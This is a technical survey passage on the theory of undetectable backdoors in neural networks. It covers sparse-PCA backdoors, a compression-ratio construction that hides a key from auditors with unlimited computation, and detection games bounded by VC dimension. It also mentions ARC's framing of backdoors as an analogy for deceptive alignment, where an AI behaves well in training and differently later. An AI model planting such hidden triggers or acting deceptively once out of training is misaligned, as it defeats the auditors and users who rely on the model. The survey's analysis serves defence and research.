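*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* applies sparse PCA to pre-trained image classifiers. Many of these end in fully connected layers, where every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The theorem's security parameter is d, the width of these layers. The theorem compares two distributions of models. Baseline models have the pre-trained weights plus Gaussian noise in some of the final layers' neurons. Backdoored models have the same noise with extra variance θ along a secret k-sparse direction. Subtracting the known pre-trained weights leaves a tester with a sparse PCA problem in which t is the number of altered neurons.

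The theorem assumes that sparse PCA detection is hard when k = d^α, with α at most 1/2, and θ = o(k√(log d/t)) as d grows. Under this assumption, every efficient tester's advantage is o(1), even if the tester can read all the weights. The reduction loses nothing for one layer and a factor of L for L layers.

A function that is o(1) can approach zero arbitrarily slowly. For example, 1/ln d is 0.16 at d = 512 and 0.12 at d = 4,096, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until d is about 10^43. The paper attributes the weak bound to the planted clique conjecture, which is stated only in terms of o(1), and adds that subexponential algorithms like that of Ding and colleagues rule out a negligible bound. A simpler argument also rules it out, because a tester who only counts the edges in the graph has a non-negligible advantage of order K²/N at planted clique.

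### Parameters and detectors in the experiments

The paper also reports experiments on three architectures and three sets of images. For one architecture, ResNet-18, d is 512 and k is 22. The ratio θ/k was between 419 and 1,164, and the number of altered neurons t was 10 or 43, depending on how many classes the images had. The theorem requires θ/k to be small compared with √(ln d/t), which is 0.79 for t = 10 and 0.38 for t = 43. In the experiments, θ/k was more than 500 times that value. A tester who had the pre-trained weights could subtract them from the altered weights and see that the changes all lie nearly along one line.

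The paper argues that θ/k doesn't increase systematically with d across the three architectures, which is compatible with the asymptotic condition. This is correct in the limit, but if θ/k stays at 419 and t at 10, √(ln d/t) doesn't overtake θ/k until the layer width reaches about 10^762,000.

The researchers ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored models and ten baseline models for each of the nine combinations of architecture and data. Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small change to the input that makes the model assign images to a single class, FeatureRE looks for a similar shortcut in the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both the input and the internal features. Their mean advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21. The overall mean of 0.12 is below the 0.16 that the theorem would allow at d = 512, and it would hardly change an auditor's belief about any one model.

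With ten backdoored and ten clean models in each combination, an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2 can easily arise by chance, and averaging absolute values makes chance differences in either direction look like detection ability. Pooling the nine combinations avoids this. Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 clean ones, so it did no better than chance. UNICORN flagged 28 backdoored models and 15 clean ones, a difference of 0.14 that is probably real.

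Checking a model's accuracy is a much simpler test, and in some cases it works better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the baseline ResNet-18 models classified 86.8% of images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The backdoored models classified 78.3% correctly, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If these accuracies are roughly normally distributed, an auditor who flags every model below 85% has an advantage of about 0.9. The auditor would have to know what accuracy to expect, and the bank may not know that. Accuracy is much less useful for detecting the backdoor in the vision transformer, another of the architectures, where the baseline models scored 97.5% and the backdoored ones 97.3%.

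So the three detectors' poor results can't confirm the theorem, because the models they were tested on don't meet its conditions. At least some of those models are also easy to detect by other means.

### Whether pre-trained weights plus noise count as clean

The theorem's baseline is a finished model with added noise, which ordinary suppliers don't produce. The paper argues that this doesn't matter, because the noised model gives the same label as the pre-trained classifier on almost every input, provided that the noise is small enough and the classifier usually prefers its chosen label by a clear margin. In the experiments, the two agreed on between 97.17% and 99.97% of images. Since the noised model behaves like the original and has no planted trigger, a detector that judges models by their behaviour should pass it. But any efficient detector that flags the backdoored models must flag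 these harmless ones almost as often.

This is a fair argument against a detector guaranteed never to reject a harmless model, but the bank needs a detector that works on the models suppliers actually deliver. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that the noised weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. If honest suppliers never add such noise, the bank can reject every noised model, as it could reject every obfuscated one under the baseline of Kalavasis and colleagues.

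However, noise is more plausible than obfuscation in an honest model. It is easy to add and may be hard to recognise. An auditor with a copy of the original weights would see it immediately. An auditor without one would have to distinguish trained weights from trained weights plus noise, and the theorem does not address how hard that is.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* compares its backdoored models with ordinarily trained ones instead of the artificial baseline. This choice leaves its claim of undetectability a conjecture, because a proof would need the distribution of ordinarily trained weights, which is unknown.

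## Compression ratio: backdoors hidden even from unlimited computation

An auditor with unlimited computation could in principle detect every white-box backdoor described so far by trying every possible key. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues posted a construction for deep networks that even this auditor would usually miss. The construction depends on the first layer's compression ratio n/m, where n is now the layer's number of inputs and m is its number of outputs.

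### A key in the first layer

Their main result, Theorem 7, applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by an m-by-n matrix A of independent Gaussian numbers, with m much smaller than n, and training never changes A.
- The later layers, taken together, neither shrink nor stretch distances by much. Their activation function is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope α instead of replacing them with zero. Each later weight matrix stretches some directions more than others, but by a factor of at most γ.
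- Inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Random matrices like A are a standard way to compress data because they roughly preserve distances, so this honest baseline is more natural than an obfuscated network. But the theorem excludes any network that trains its first layer. It also excludes most classifiers, including the bank's, because a layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to a few class scores sends very different vectors to the same output. The theorem suits embedding models, which turn each input into a list of numbers so that similar inputs get similar lists. A bank could use such a model to compare a customer's photograph with the one on file.

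The key is a vector z with n entries, each 1 or −1. Snoogle draws z at random and then draws each row of A from the Gaussian distribution, restricted to rows whose inner product with z is at most κ√n in absolute value, where κ is small, about 2^(-n/m). Without the restriction, the inner product would typically be about √n in absolute value. Snoogle does the rest of the training honestly. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the network gives nearly the same output for x + z as for x.

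Adding z changes each pixel by one grey level, which nobody would notice. Snoogle can also add 50z, which covers the picture with heavy noise but increases the gap between the outputs only by a factor of about 50. The bank's system would then treat two very different pictures as the same. But Snoogle can't choose the second picture freely, because it is always the first plus a multiple of z. The backdoor is also replicable, like the one for random Fourier features, because the difference between the two pictures reveals the key, up to scale.

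### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions with densities ρ₀ and ρ₁ is

½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx.

The total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and honestly trained models equals the largest distinguishing advantage any test can have, however much computation it uses. The best test flags a model exactly when Snoogle, the malicious trainer, is more likely than an honest trainer to produce it.

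Theorem 7 bounds the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, by Õ(√(m/n)), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are omitted. The theorem establishes statistical undetectability without any unproven assumption.

Unlimited computation doesn't help the auditor much because honest matrices have vectors like z too. There are 2^n vectors with entries 1 and −1, and an honest matrix meets Snoogle's condition for any one of them with probability about (0.8κ)^m. If κ = 4·2^(-n/m), an average of about 3.2^m vectors meet the condition for an honest matrix, or roughly 10^14 for m = 28. An exhaustive search would therefore find keys in honest and backdoored models alike, and Snoogle's only advantage is that it knows one of the keys to its own model.

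The two distributions still differ slightly, because Snoogle is more likely to draw a matrix that has many keys. If N(A) is the number of keys in A, Snoogle's density at A is the honest density multiplied by N(A) and divided by the average of N. The distributions would be identical if every matrix had the same number of keys. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore prove that N varies little:

E[N²]/E[N]² ≤ 1 + O((m/n)·log(n/m) + e^(-Ω(m))).

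The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the logarithm of this ratio. (The statement of their theorem has log(m/n), which would be negative, but the proof has log(n/m).)

The term m/n comes from pairs of possible keys. Two possible keys chosen at random usually have a correlation ρ of about 1/√n. This correlation raises the probability that both are keys of the same matrix by a factor of at most (1 − ρ²)^(-m/2), or about 1 + m/(2n). The increase is tiny for each pair, but almost all pairs contribute to the term.

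Theorem 4 in the same paper shows that the bound is tight up to the logarithm. The proof uses the sum of squared weights as its test. Snoogle's rows have almost no component along z, so the sum averages about mn − m instead of mn, and the auditor's advantage is about 0.28·√(m/n). The same test also gives an auditor some advantage against the sparse PCA backdoor.

This advantage is only polynomially small, not negligible, so the backdoor doesn't meet Goldwasser and colleagues' definition of white-box undetectability. Snoogle would need a compression ratio of about 10^23 to bring the advantage gained by adding squares down to 2^(-40).

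### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as δ₁/δ₀. For any input, Snoogle can use the key to find another whose output is within δ₀ of the first input's output. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair of distinct inputs whose outputs are within δ₁ of each other, except with negligible probability. A strength above 1 means that the key lets Snoogle find pairs with closer outputs than any efficient algorithm could find without it.

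For a network of depth d, Theorem 7 gives a strength of at least

α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√n · m^(1/2+ε) · γ^(d−1)),

up to a constant factor, for any fixed ε > 0. The factor 2^(n/m) reflects how close Az is to zero, and the powers of α and γ allow for distortion in the later layers. In a more general theorem that leads to this one, the paper's values for δ₀ and δ₁ are both too small by a factor of √n compared with its own lemmas, but their ratio is right.

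This guarantee needs a computational assumption, because an outsider with unlimited time could search for z or something better. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm, given A, can find a nonzero vector x of bounded integers for which every entry of Ax is below m^(-ε). If an outsider found two inputs with nearly equal outputs, the difference between the inputs would be such an x, since the later layers can't map distant vectors to nearby outputs.

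Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, derive this kind of hardness from CLWE, the lattice-based problem behind the backdoor for random Fourier features. Their proof treats the columns a₁, …, a_n of A as CLWE samples with a secret vector s. Each column comes with a number b_j, which is either ⟨s, a_j⟩ plus a small error, mod 1, or random. If the b_j are not random, x₁b₁ + … + x_nb_n equals ⟨s, Ax⟩ plus small errors, up to a whole number. This sum is therefore close to a whole number when Ax is nearly zero, whereas with random b_j it could be anything. Whoever can find x can use this difference to solve CLWE.

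In this argument s has m entries and n is the number of samples, so the hardness is stated in terms of m, and n and the range of the inputs are at most polynomial in m. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, give a related proof directly from lattice problems, again with the number of rows as the dimension. Their result nearly matches the best known algorithms, but only if n is a large power of m. They leave open whether it extends to n proportional to m.

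The theorem thus allows the auditor an advantage as large as √(m/n) but requires an outsider's chance of matching the key to be negligible. The total variation bound alone would not ensure that the outsider's chance is negligible, because the outsider might succeed on the small fraction of matrices that Snoogle draws too often. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore use a different measure of closeness, the Rényi divergence, to show that an outsider who succeeds with probability p on backdoored models must succeed with probability at least about p² on honest ones. If the probability of success on honest models is at most 2^(-80), the probability on backdoored models is at most about 2^(-40).

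### The earlier backdoor scores below one

Bogdanov and colleagues put the compression ratio below one for Goldwasser and colleagues' CLWE-based backdoor, which outsiders can outperform. Because that backdoor flips labels, the ratio compares the size of Snoogle's change to the input with the size of the change an outsider would need.

They don't spell out the argument, but a rough calculation supports it. If an outsider adds a random vector of length 1 to the input, the angle of each cosine feature shifts randomly, with a standard deviation of one full turn. This scrambles the features and makes the new label close to a coin toss, so a few tries should be enough to flip it. Snoogle's trigger for 784 inputs is at least six times as long as that vector. Such scrambling would also explain why the random fake keys that Collins and colleagues tried worked.

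### The bounds at real sizes

The table evaluates both parts of Theorem 7 for three first layers. The last column is for the layer that Bogdanov and colleagues used in an experiment with images of clothing.

| | n = 150,528, m = 512 | n = 784, m = 28 | n = 784, m = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(m/n) | 0.058 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| √((m/n)·ln(n/m)) | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Bound on the auditor's advantage, with the proof's constants | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
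| Advantage from adding squares | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| n/m | 294 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Strength before later layers, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) | 2^281 | 2^21 | 0.02 |

The hidden logarithm roughly doubles the bound in the first two columns. An unknown constant could matter more, since a factor of 3 would raise the 0.34 above 1, where it guarantees nothing. But the constants can be worked out from the proof, and doing so with κ = 4·2^(-n/m) gives the third row. For the large image, when half of the models are backdoored, an auditor with unlimited computation would be right at most 54% of the time, and one who only adds squares about 51% of the time. These figures are for a single model, and an auditor who sees many models from one trainer can do better.

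The strength of 2^281 assumes weights with about 300 binary digits. Rounding alone gives Az a length of about 4 × 10^(-13) in double precision and about 2 × 10^(-4) in single precision. The length would be about 8,800 for an ordinary vector with entries 1 and −1. The key would therefore still be remarkable, but its strength would be far below 2^281.

Depth also weakens the guarantee. With the common default slope of α = 0.01, each leaky ReLU can reduce the guaranteed strength by a factor of 100. For n = 784 and m = 28, the guaranteed strength is then about 2 at depth three and below 1 at depth four. Bogdanov and colleagues illustrate their theorem in Corollary 3 with m = √n, a depth of n^(1/4), a slope of at least 0.01, and γ up to 2^(n^(1/5)), which gives a strength of 2^(Ω(m)). For n = 150,528, the network has 388 first-layer outputs and about 20 layers, and the formula gives more than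 2^30 if its constant is 1. For n = 784, it has 28 first-layer outputs and about five layers, whose leaky ReLUs alone can reduce the strength by a factor of 2^33, which more than cancels the factor of 2^28.

### Why the first layer can't be too narrow

For a fixed number of inputs, a smaller m makes the backdoor harder to detect and brings Az closer to zero. But m is also the dimension of the problem an outsider has to solve, and that problem appears easy at m = 28.

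The outsider may use any whole numbers within the range of the inputs, not just 1 and −1. By the rule of thumb for lattice reduction used for random Fourier features, an algorithm that achieves a factor of 1.01^n, where n is the dimension of the lattice, could work with 250 of the 784 columns. It should find a vector x with entries up to 255 for which Ax is about 10^(-14) long, while Snoogle's Az would be about 10^(-6) long. If this estimate is right, the key gives Snoogle no special power at this size, and its real strength is below one.

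At m = 512, the same method finds nothing useful, so the key seems safe from it. But the proof adds little assurance because it assumes the hardness of a lattice problem of dimension at most 512 with an approximation factor of about 2^34 for 8-bit images, and LLL typically achieves a smaller factor, about 2^15, in that dimension.

### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer was a frozen 256-by-784 matrix, and a training penalty limited how much the later weight matrices distorted distances. A linear classifier on the embeddings correctly classified about 89% of test images, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

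To make the effect visible, they added a multiple of z to each image, after making the images greyer so that every pixel stayed in the valid range. This reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, an ankle boot's embedding was much closer to that of its backdoored version than to that of another ankle boot. These results show that a network can learn something useful under the three constraints, and that the key works.

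The experiment doesn't test the theorem's guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave the total variation distance at concrete sizes to future work. At n/m = 3.1, the theorem guarantees neither a small distance nor a strength above 1. Snoogle can make the key much stronger by choosing κ far below 2^(-n/m), but honest matrices would then almost never contain such a vector, so an auditor with unlimited computation could detect the backdoor by finding one.

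Their other experiment is in this situation too. They planted keys in matrices with n = 100 and m = 10, 20 or 30, and ran three algorithms that look for vectors with entries −1, 0 and 1 whose product with A is short. The shortest products they found had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13, more than 10^8 times the length the key achieved. But an honest matrix of these sizes would contain fewer than 10^(-60) equally good keys on average. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical undetectability fails when κ is this small, but consider it plausible that no efficient test would detect the planted key.

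They also tried LLL on matrices with up to 50 columns, with n = 10m/3. It failed to find the key whenever κ was at least 10^(-m/3). They expect rounding errors to make LLL fail on larger matrices, but higher-precision software can avoid these errors. They expect that allowing entries up to 128 would make little difference. This is doubtful for narrow layers, where allowing larger entries makes it much easier for lattice reduction to succeed, as in the estimate for m = 28.

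### Proving who trained a model

Snoogle can also use the same key, z, to prove that it trained a model. If somebody disputes this, Snoogle can reveal z. A verifier then runs the model on an all-zeros input and on z, and accepts the claim if the two outputs are close enough. This takes only two queries and no access to the weights. Under the lattice assumption, Bogdanov and colleagues prove that nobody else can produce an acceptable proof with more than negligible probability, even after reading the whole model. Planting the mark hardly affects the model's behaviour, because the total variation distance limits how much the probability of any outcome can change.

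The proof works only once in this form, because anyone who has seen z can present it again. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which would let Snoogle prove that it knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are often slow, but they expect them to be practical here because the verifier only has to run the model twice. The narrow layer with m = 28 would also be a poor choice here, because an outsider who can find a better vector than z can claim to have trained the model.

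## Model capacity: when a trigger can be recognised at run time

A bank that can't tell whether its loan classifier contains a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when a customer submits one. It then has the input as extra evidence and can check whether the model's answer to it is out of place. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) showed that whether a detector with unlimited computation can do this depends on the model's capacity, meaning how many different patterns of answers the model could produce with other weights.

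### The game

Their definition is a game between an attacker and a detector. It concerns a class F of functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1, such as all the classifiers that one network can compute as its weights vary. The game has four moves:

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
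3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must give x* the opposite label from f, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the detector receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*. The detector should accept x and flag x*.

If f* breaks the rules of move 3, a detector that receives it wins automatically. The detector can read the full description of the function it receives and draw any number of inputs from D, with labels from that function. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Because the coin is fair, a confidence of 99% means a distinguishing advantage of 0.98.

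In the loan example, D is the stream of applications. Suppose one applicant pays Snoogle before it delivers the classifier, and Snoogle alters the classifier to approve that applicant's application exactly as written. When the application arrives, the detector has to recognise that an unaltered classifier would have refused it.

This backdoor differs from those built on signatures or lattices, where the key holder can turn any input into a trigger. The signature backdoor changes the model's answer on a far smaller fraction of ordinary inputs than any realistic ε. The theorem still gives no guarantee against it, because a signed application is not a random draw from D.

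### Why chance picks the trigger after the attacker picks f

An attacker who could choose the trigger would always win. They would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, choose as the trigger an input x* on which the functions differ, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. The detector could not tell which function was the original.

A random trigger is not enough if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, which output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose D is uniform and the attacker, having seen x*, lets f be the indicator of x* and f* the indicator of some other random input. The two functions differ on only two of the 2^n inputs, and f* gives x* the wrong label, as the rules require, because it outputs the usual 0 there while f outputs 1. In both cases the detector sees the indicator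 of one random input together with another random input, so it can only guess.

This attack fails when the steps happen in the correct order. The attacker must first commit to f, say the indicator of some input a. Then x* is drawn at random, and it is almost certainly not a, so f(x*) = 0. The only function in the class that outputs 1 on x* is the indicator of x*, so the attacker must choose that as the backdoored function. The detector can therefore flag any input on which the function it is given outputs 1, and it will wrongly flag an ordinary input with probability only 1/2^n.

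The assumption that the trigger is random also matters in practice. If Snoogle can choose which applicant to help, it will pick a borderline case on which honest classifiers disagree, so an approval won't look suspicious.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more serious failure of the assumption. ARC studied the game as a model of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can behave differently later. Such a system would act on clues that it is no longer in training, and these clues are not random inputs.

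### VC dimension and Theorem 4.1

A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Indicator functions of single inputs have VC dimension 1, because none of them outputs 1 on two different inputs. The class of all functions on n bits shatters the whole input space, so its VC dimension is 2^n.

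Christiano and colleagues name the input length n as their security parameter, but as these two examples show, n says little about capacity. Their Theorem 4.1 depends on n only through the VC dimension d. It states that the best confidence any detector can achieve is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε)),

where Θ(d·ε) stands for a quantity between two constant multiples of d·ε. So the confidence tends to 1 as n grows exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d.

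The proof shows that, for every d ≥ 1, some detector wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and against some attacker no detector wins with probability above max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2). These bounds hold at every fixed size and require no unproven assumptions, so anyone who knows d and ε can calculate a guarantee for a particular model.

### Predicting the original label

The detector tries to work out what f would have answered on the suspicious input, even though it may hold only f*. It proceeds as follows:

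1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with the function in hand.
2. From these examples alone, predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh inputs until there are r predictions.
4. Flag the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

For step 2, Christiano and colleagues use a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth whose probability of error is at most d/m. It lists all the ways in which functions in F can label the m inputs, including the suspicious one, and draws an arrow between any two labellings that differ on a single input. The arrows can always be directed so that at most d of them leave any one labelling. If both labels for the suspicious input fit the examples, the method predicts the label that the arrow points to. It errs only if an arrow leaves the true labelling at the suspicious input. The bound follows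 because at most d arrows leave the true labelling and a random input is equally likely to be any of the m. The method takes exponential time in general.

If the detector is given f and an ordinary input, each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. The probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong is then at most 2d/m. The same bound applies to ordinary inputs to a backdoored model, because f* also belongs to F.

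If the detector holds f* and the trigger, a prediction can go wrong in two ways. First, the examples may include an input on which f* and f differ. The probability of this is at most (m − 1)ε, and choosing m just above 1/(5ε) keeps it to at most 1/5. Because each prediction uses fresh examples, the probability that this happens in a quarter or more of the r predictions is at most e^(−r/200). Second, the method may err even when all the labels agree with f. The probability that this happens in a quarter or more of the predictions is at most 4d/m. For the majority of predictions to be wrong, at least one of these two errors must occur in a quarter or more of them.

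Averaging over the coin toss, the detector fails with probability at most

3d/m + e^(−r/200)/2,

and 3d/m is less than 15dε. More predictions shrink only the second term, because the method may err on the same difficult inputs every time.

The product d·ε arises from two limits on m, the number of examples the detector uses. The detector needs enough examples to learn the function, so m must be much larger than d. It also needs few enough to miss the attacker's changes, so m can't be much larger than 1/ε. Both conditions can hold only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. A backdoor that changes fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch in this game, although it is harder to find by testing the model on random inputs.

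The voting argument comes from *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022). Their attacker may replace a fraction η of the training examples to make the learner misjudge one particular input. They prove that the smallest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to d·η when some function in the class fits the untampered data perfectly. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker instead changes the finished function to another function in F.

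The appendix to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* gives an alternative to voting. The detector draws one random function h from F and flags the input if h disagrees on it with the function being checked. The probability of drawing h falls off exponentially with the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ. An attacker who changes a fraction ε of the answers barely alters these probabilities, and so has little influence on h. The chance of failure is at most of order d·ε·log(1/(dε)). Christiano and colleagues prefer this version for practical use because it needs only one draw, which might be approximated by adding noise to the model's weights.

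### The matching attack

Against an attacker who uses the class's full capacity, no detector can do much better than voting. The attacker picks a set of d inputs that F shatters and singles out one of them, s. D gives probability ε to each of the other d − 1 inputs and the remaining probability to s. (If (d − 1)ε exceeds 1, the attacker gives each of them 1/(d − 1) instead.) The original function f labels s with 0 and each of the others by a coin toss. If the trigger is not s, the attacker flips the trigger's label and changes nothing else, which is always possible because F shatters the set.

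A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the detector has no useful information unless its input is s. It therefore must guess with probability (d − 1)ε, which gives the bound 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), it guesses every time.

### Numbers for a VC dimension of 1,000

For d = 1,000 and a target failure probability of 1%, setting 15dε = 0.01 gives ε ≈ 7 × 10^(-7), or one changed input in 1.5 million. Each vote then needs about 300,000 examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest about 200·ln(1/δ) votes, which is 921 for δ = 0.01. At that number, the term e^(−r/200)/2 still adds half a percentage point, and it becomes negligible only at about 1,500 votes. The bank can get the labels by running the model, but it would need nearly 300 million applications for 921 votes.

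The attack shows that no detector can guarantee 99% if ε is above 2 × 10^(-5). The theorem does not settle whether a detector can when ε is between 7 × 10^(-7) and 2 × 10^(-5), a factor of 30.

A single vote (r = 1) needs far fewer examples and is not much less reliable. Its failure probability is at most d/m + mε/2, and this bound is smallest at m = √(2d/ε). For the same d and ε, that gives about 55,000 examples and a failure probability of at most 3.7%.

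### The VC dimension of a million-parameter network

ARC states that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For deep networks it can be considerably larger. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers lies between

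c·W·L·log(W/L) and C·W·L·log W

for some constants c and C.

The lower-bound construction shows how a network can memorise more labels than it has parameters. The input has two groups of bits, with exactly one bit set to 1 in each group. The bit in the first group selects one of the network's weights, the bit in the second selects a position in that weight's binary expansion, and the later layers read out the digit at that position. With a million parameters and eight layers, the formula allows about 906,000 such weights with 12 digits each, which fit easily into an ordinary 32-bit weight. The network can therefore store about 10.9 million labels.

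A more typical network, which decides whether a 784-pixel image shows a particular digit, might have three hidden layers of 512 neurons and so 927,745 parameters. The explicit formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives an upper bound of 55 million on its VC dimension. Counting functions gives a tighter bound of about 30 million if each parameter is stored in 32 bits, because a class whose functions can each be described in R bits contains at most 2^R functions and so can't shatter more than R inputs. The network's VC dimension is at least 785, because it can reproduce any linear classifier.

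The table converts these figures into values of ε for a confidence of 99%, ignoring the error from a finite number of votes.

| Function class | VC dimension | Voting reaches 99% for ε up to | No detector guarantees 99% for ε above | Examples per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 1,000 | 7 × 10^(-7) | 2 × 10^(-5) | 3 × 10^5 |
| Digit network, 927,745 weights of 32 bits | 785 to 30 million | 2 × 10^(-11) | 3 × 10^(-5) | 9 × 10^9 |
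| Eight-layer memorising network, 1 million weights of 32 bits | 11 to 32 million | 2 × 10^(-11) | 2 × 10^(-9) | 10^10 |
| Language model giving yes/no answers, 7 billion weights of 16 bits | at most 112 billion | 6 × 10^(-15) | unknown | 3 × 10^13 |

The guarantee thus applies to a million-parameter network only if ε is no more than about 2 × 10^(-11), or one changed input in 50 billion. A careful attacker might well meet this condition, since a change that affects only one exact image could have a far smaller ε. But the bank can't check it, because it doesn't have f to compare with the delivered model. In the eight-layer class, an attacker with ε = 9 × 10^(-8) can reduce every detector to guessing, and a test on a million random inputs would have only about a 9% chance of including a changed one.

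For language models, prompt length matters too. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies transformers, the architecture behind these models, in a simplified form where each attention step picks out only the highest-scoring positions. It shows that for prompts of T tokens, the VC dimension is at most of order L·W·log(TW), with a nearly matching lower bound. If W is a million, lengthening the prompts from a thousand tokens to a million raises this upper bound by only a third.

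### Learning in practice

These values of ε are probably far too pessimistic for real models. They allow for an attacker who chooses both the distribution and the original function. The memorising network's worst case is a table of random labels indexed by inputs with two bits set. In practice, the bank's customers determine the distribution of loan applications, and a useful classifier follows regularities that another model can learn from far fewer examples. ARC calls VC bounds for neural networks "notoriously weak", but notes that the detector relies on learning and so benefits whenever learning works better than the bounds suggest.

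Suppose that networks trained on 60,000 images labelled by the delivered model disagree with it on 2% of new images. That 2% replaces d/m in the proof. For any ε up to 3 × 10^(-6), voting would then wrongly flag at most 4% of ordinary images and miss at most 8% of random triggers, apart from the error due to a finite number of votes. Taking 900 votes would require 54 million fresh images. Using a single retrained network is practical, and the bank could reuse it for every input. It would wrongly flag 2% of ordinary images, which the bank would have to investigate, and at ε = 10^(-7) it would miss at most 2.6% of triggers. The 2.6% bound would still apply only to random triggers.

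Measurements of how much models memorise also give smaller numbers than the VC bounds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style models on random data, which offer nothing to generalise from, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels in another family of transformers. For a million parameters, these figures come to 3.6 million and 0.8 million bits, compared with the 10.9 million labels in the memorising network. They can't replace the VC dimension in Theorem 4.1, because they measure what models store through training, while the attacker in the game may set the weights by hand.

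### Backdoor detection as hypothesis testing

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion from a different definition. Their attacker leaves the training procedure alone but replaces a fraction γ of the N training examples, which come from a clean distribution P₀, with draws from another distribution, P_b. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the attacker tampered with the data. Its error probability must be at most α for every pair P₀ and P_b whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. When β is small, the two distributions hardly overlap.

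The quantity that governs their impossibility result is the alphabet size |X|, the number of different training examples that could exist. Theorem 1 states that a detector with error α requires

N ≥ (log 2α)/2 + √((log 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·log(1/(2α))).

For large alphabets this is roughly √(β|X|·log(1/(2α))). If |X| is infinite, no detector does better than guessing. The bound holds even for a detector given the training data and the exact P₀, so extra clean examples don't help.

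In the proof, P₀ is uniform over all possible examples. The attacker draws a secret list of about β|X| examples from P₀ and takes every backdoored example from that list. The training data look exactly like clean data until some entry on the list is drawn twice. As in the birthday problem, repeats become likely only when N is around the square root of the list's length.

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, Pichler and colleagues calculate that N must be at least 10^116 for black-and-white images of 784 pixels and 10^942 for greyscale ones. If the bank's application form takes 300 bits, the formula gives a minimum of about 6 × 10^43 training examples. The minimum is as low as a few dozen only for the smallest dataset they consider, flower measurements with about two million possible entries. Meeting the minimum is necessary but not sufficient for detection. Their Theorem 2 guarantees that a detector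 exists once N is somewhat larger than |X|²/γ², which for the flower data with γ = 0.1 means about 4 × 10^15 examples.

The result is weaker than it looks from these numbers. In the proof, P₀ is uniform over both inputs and labels, so the labels are random and a classifier has nothing to learn. The definition also doesn't require the trained model to misbehave, and the "backdoor" in the proof consists of ordinary-looking examples that appear too often. The theorem rules out a detector that works for every data distribution and every attacker, but Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings. They also criticise almost all published defences for being tested only on backdoored models, with no report of how often they flag clean ones.

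The obstacle remains even when the detector has a suspicious input to examine. Pichler and colleagues prove a version for single inputs, with the same bound on N when clean and backdoored inputs are equally likely. The detector of Christiano and colleagues succeeds because f and f* both belong to a class of limited capacity. If F contained every function on n bits, its VC dimension d would be 2^n, and an attacker who changed the function's output on one of the 2^n inputs under a uniform D would limit every detector to a confidence of 1/2 + 2^(−(n+1)). For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, that class has a VC dimension of 2^784, or about 10^236, while the digit network's is at most 30 million.

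## Polynomial-time trigger detection, and where obfuscation defeats it

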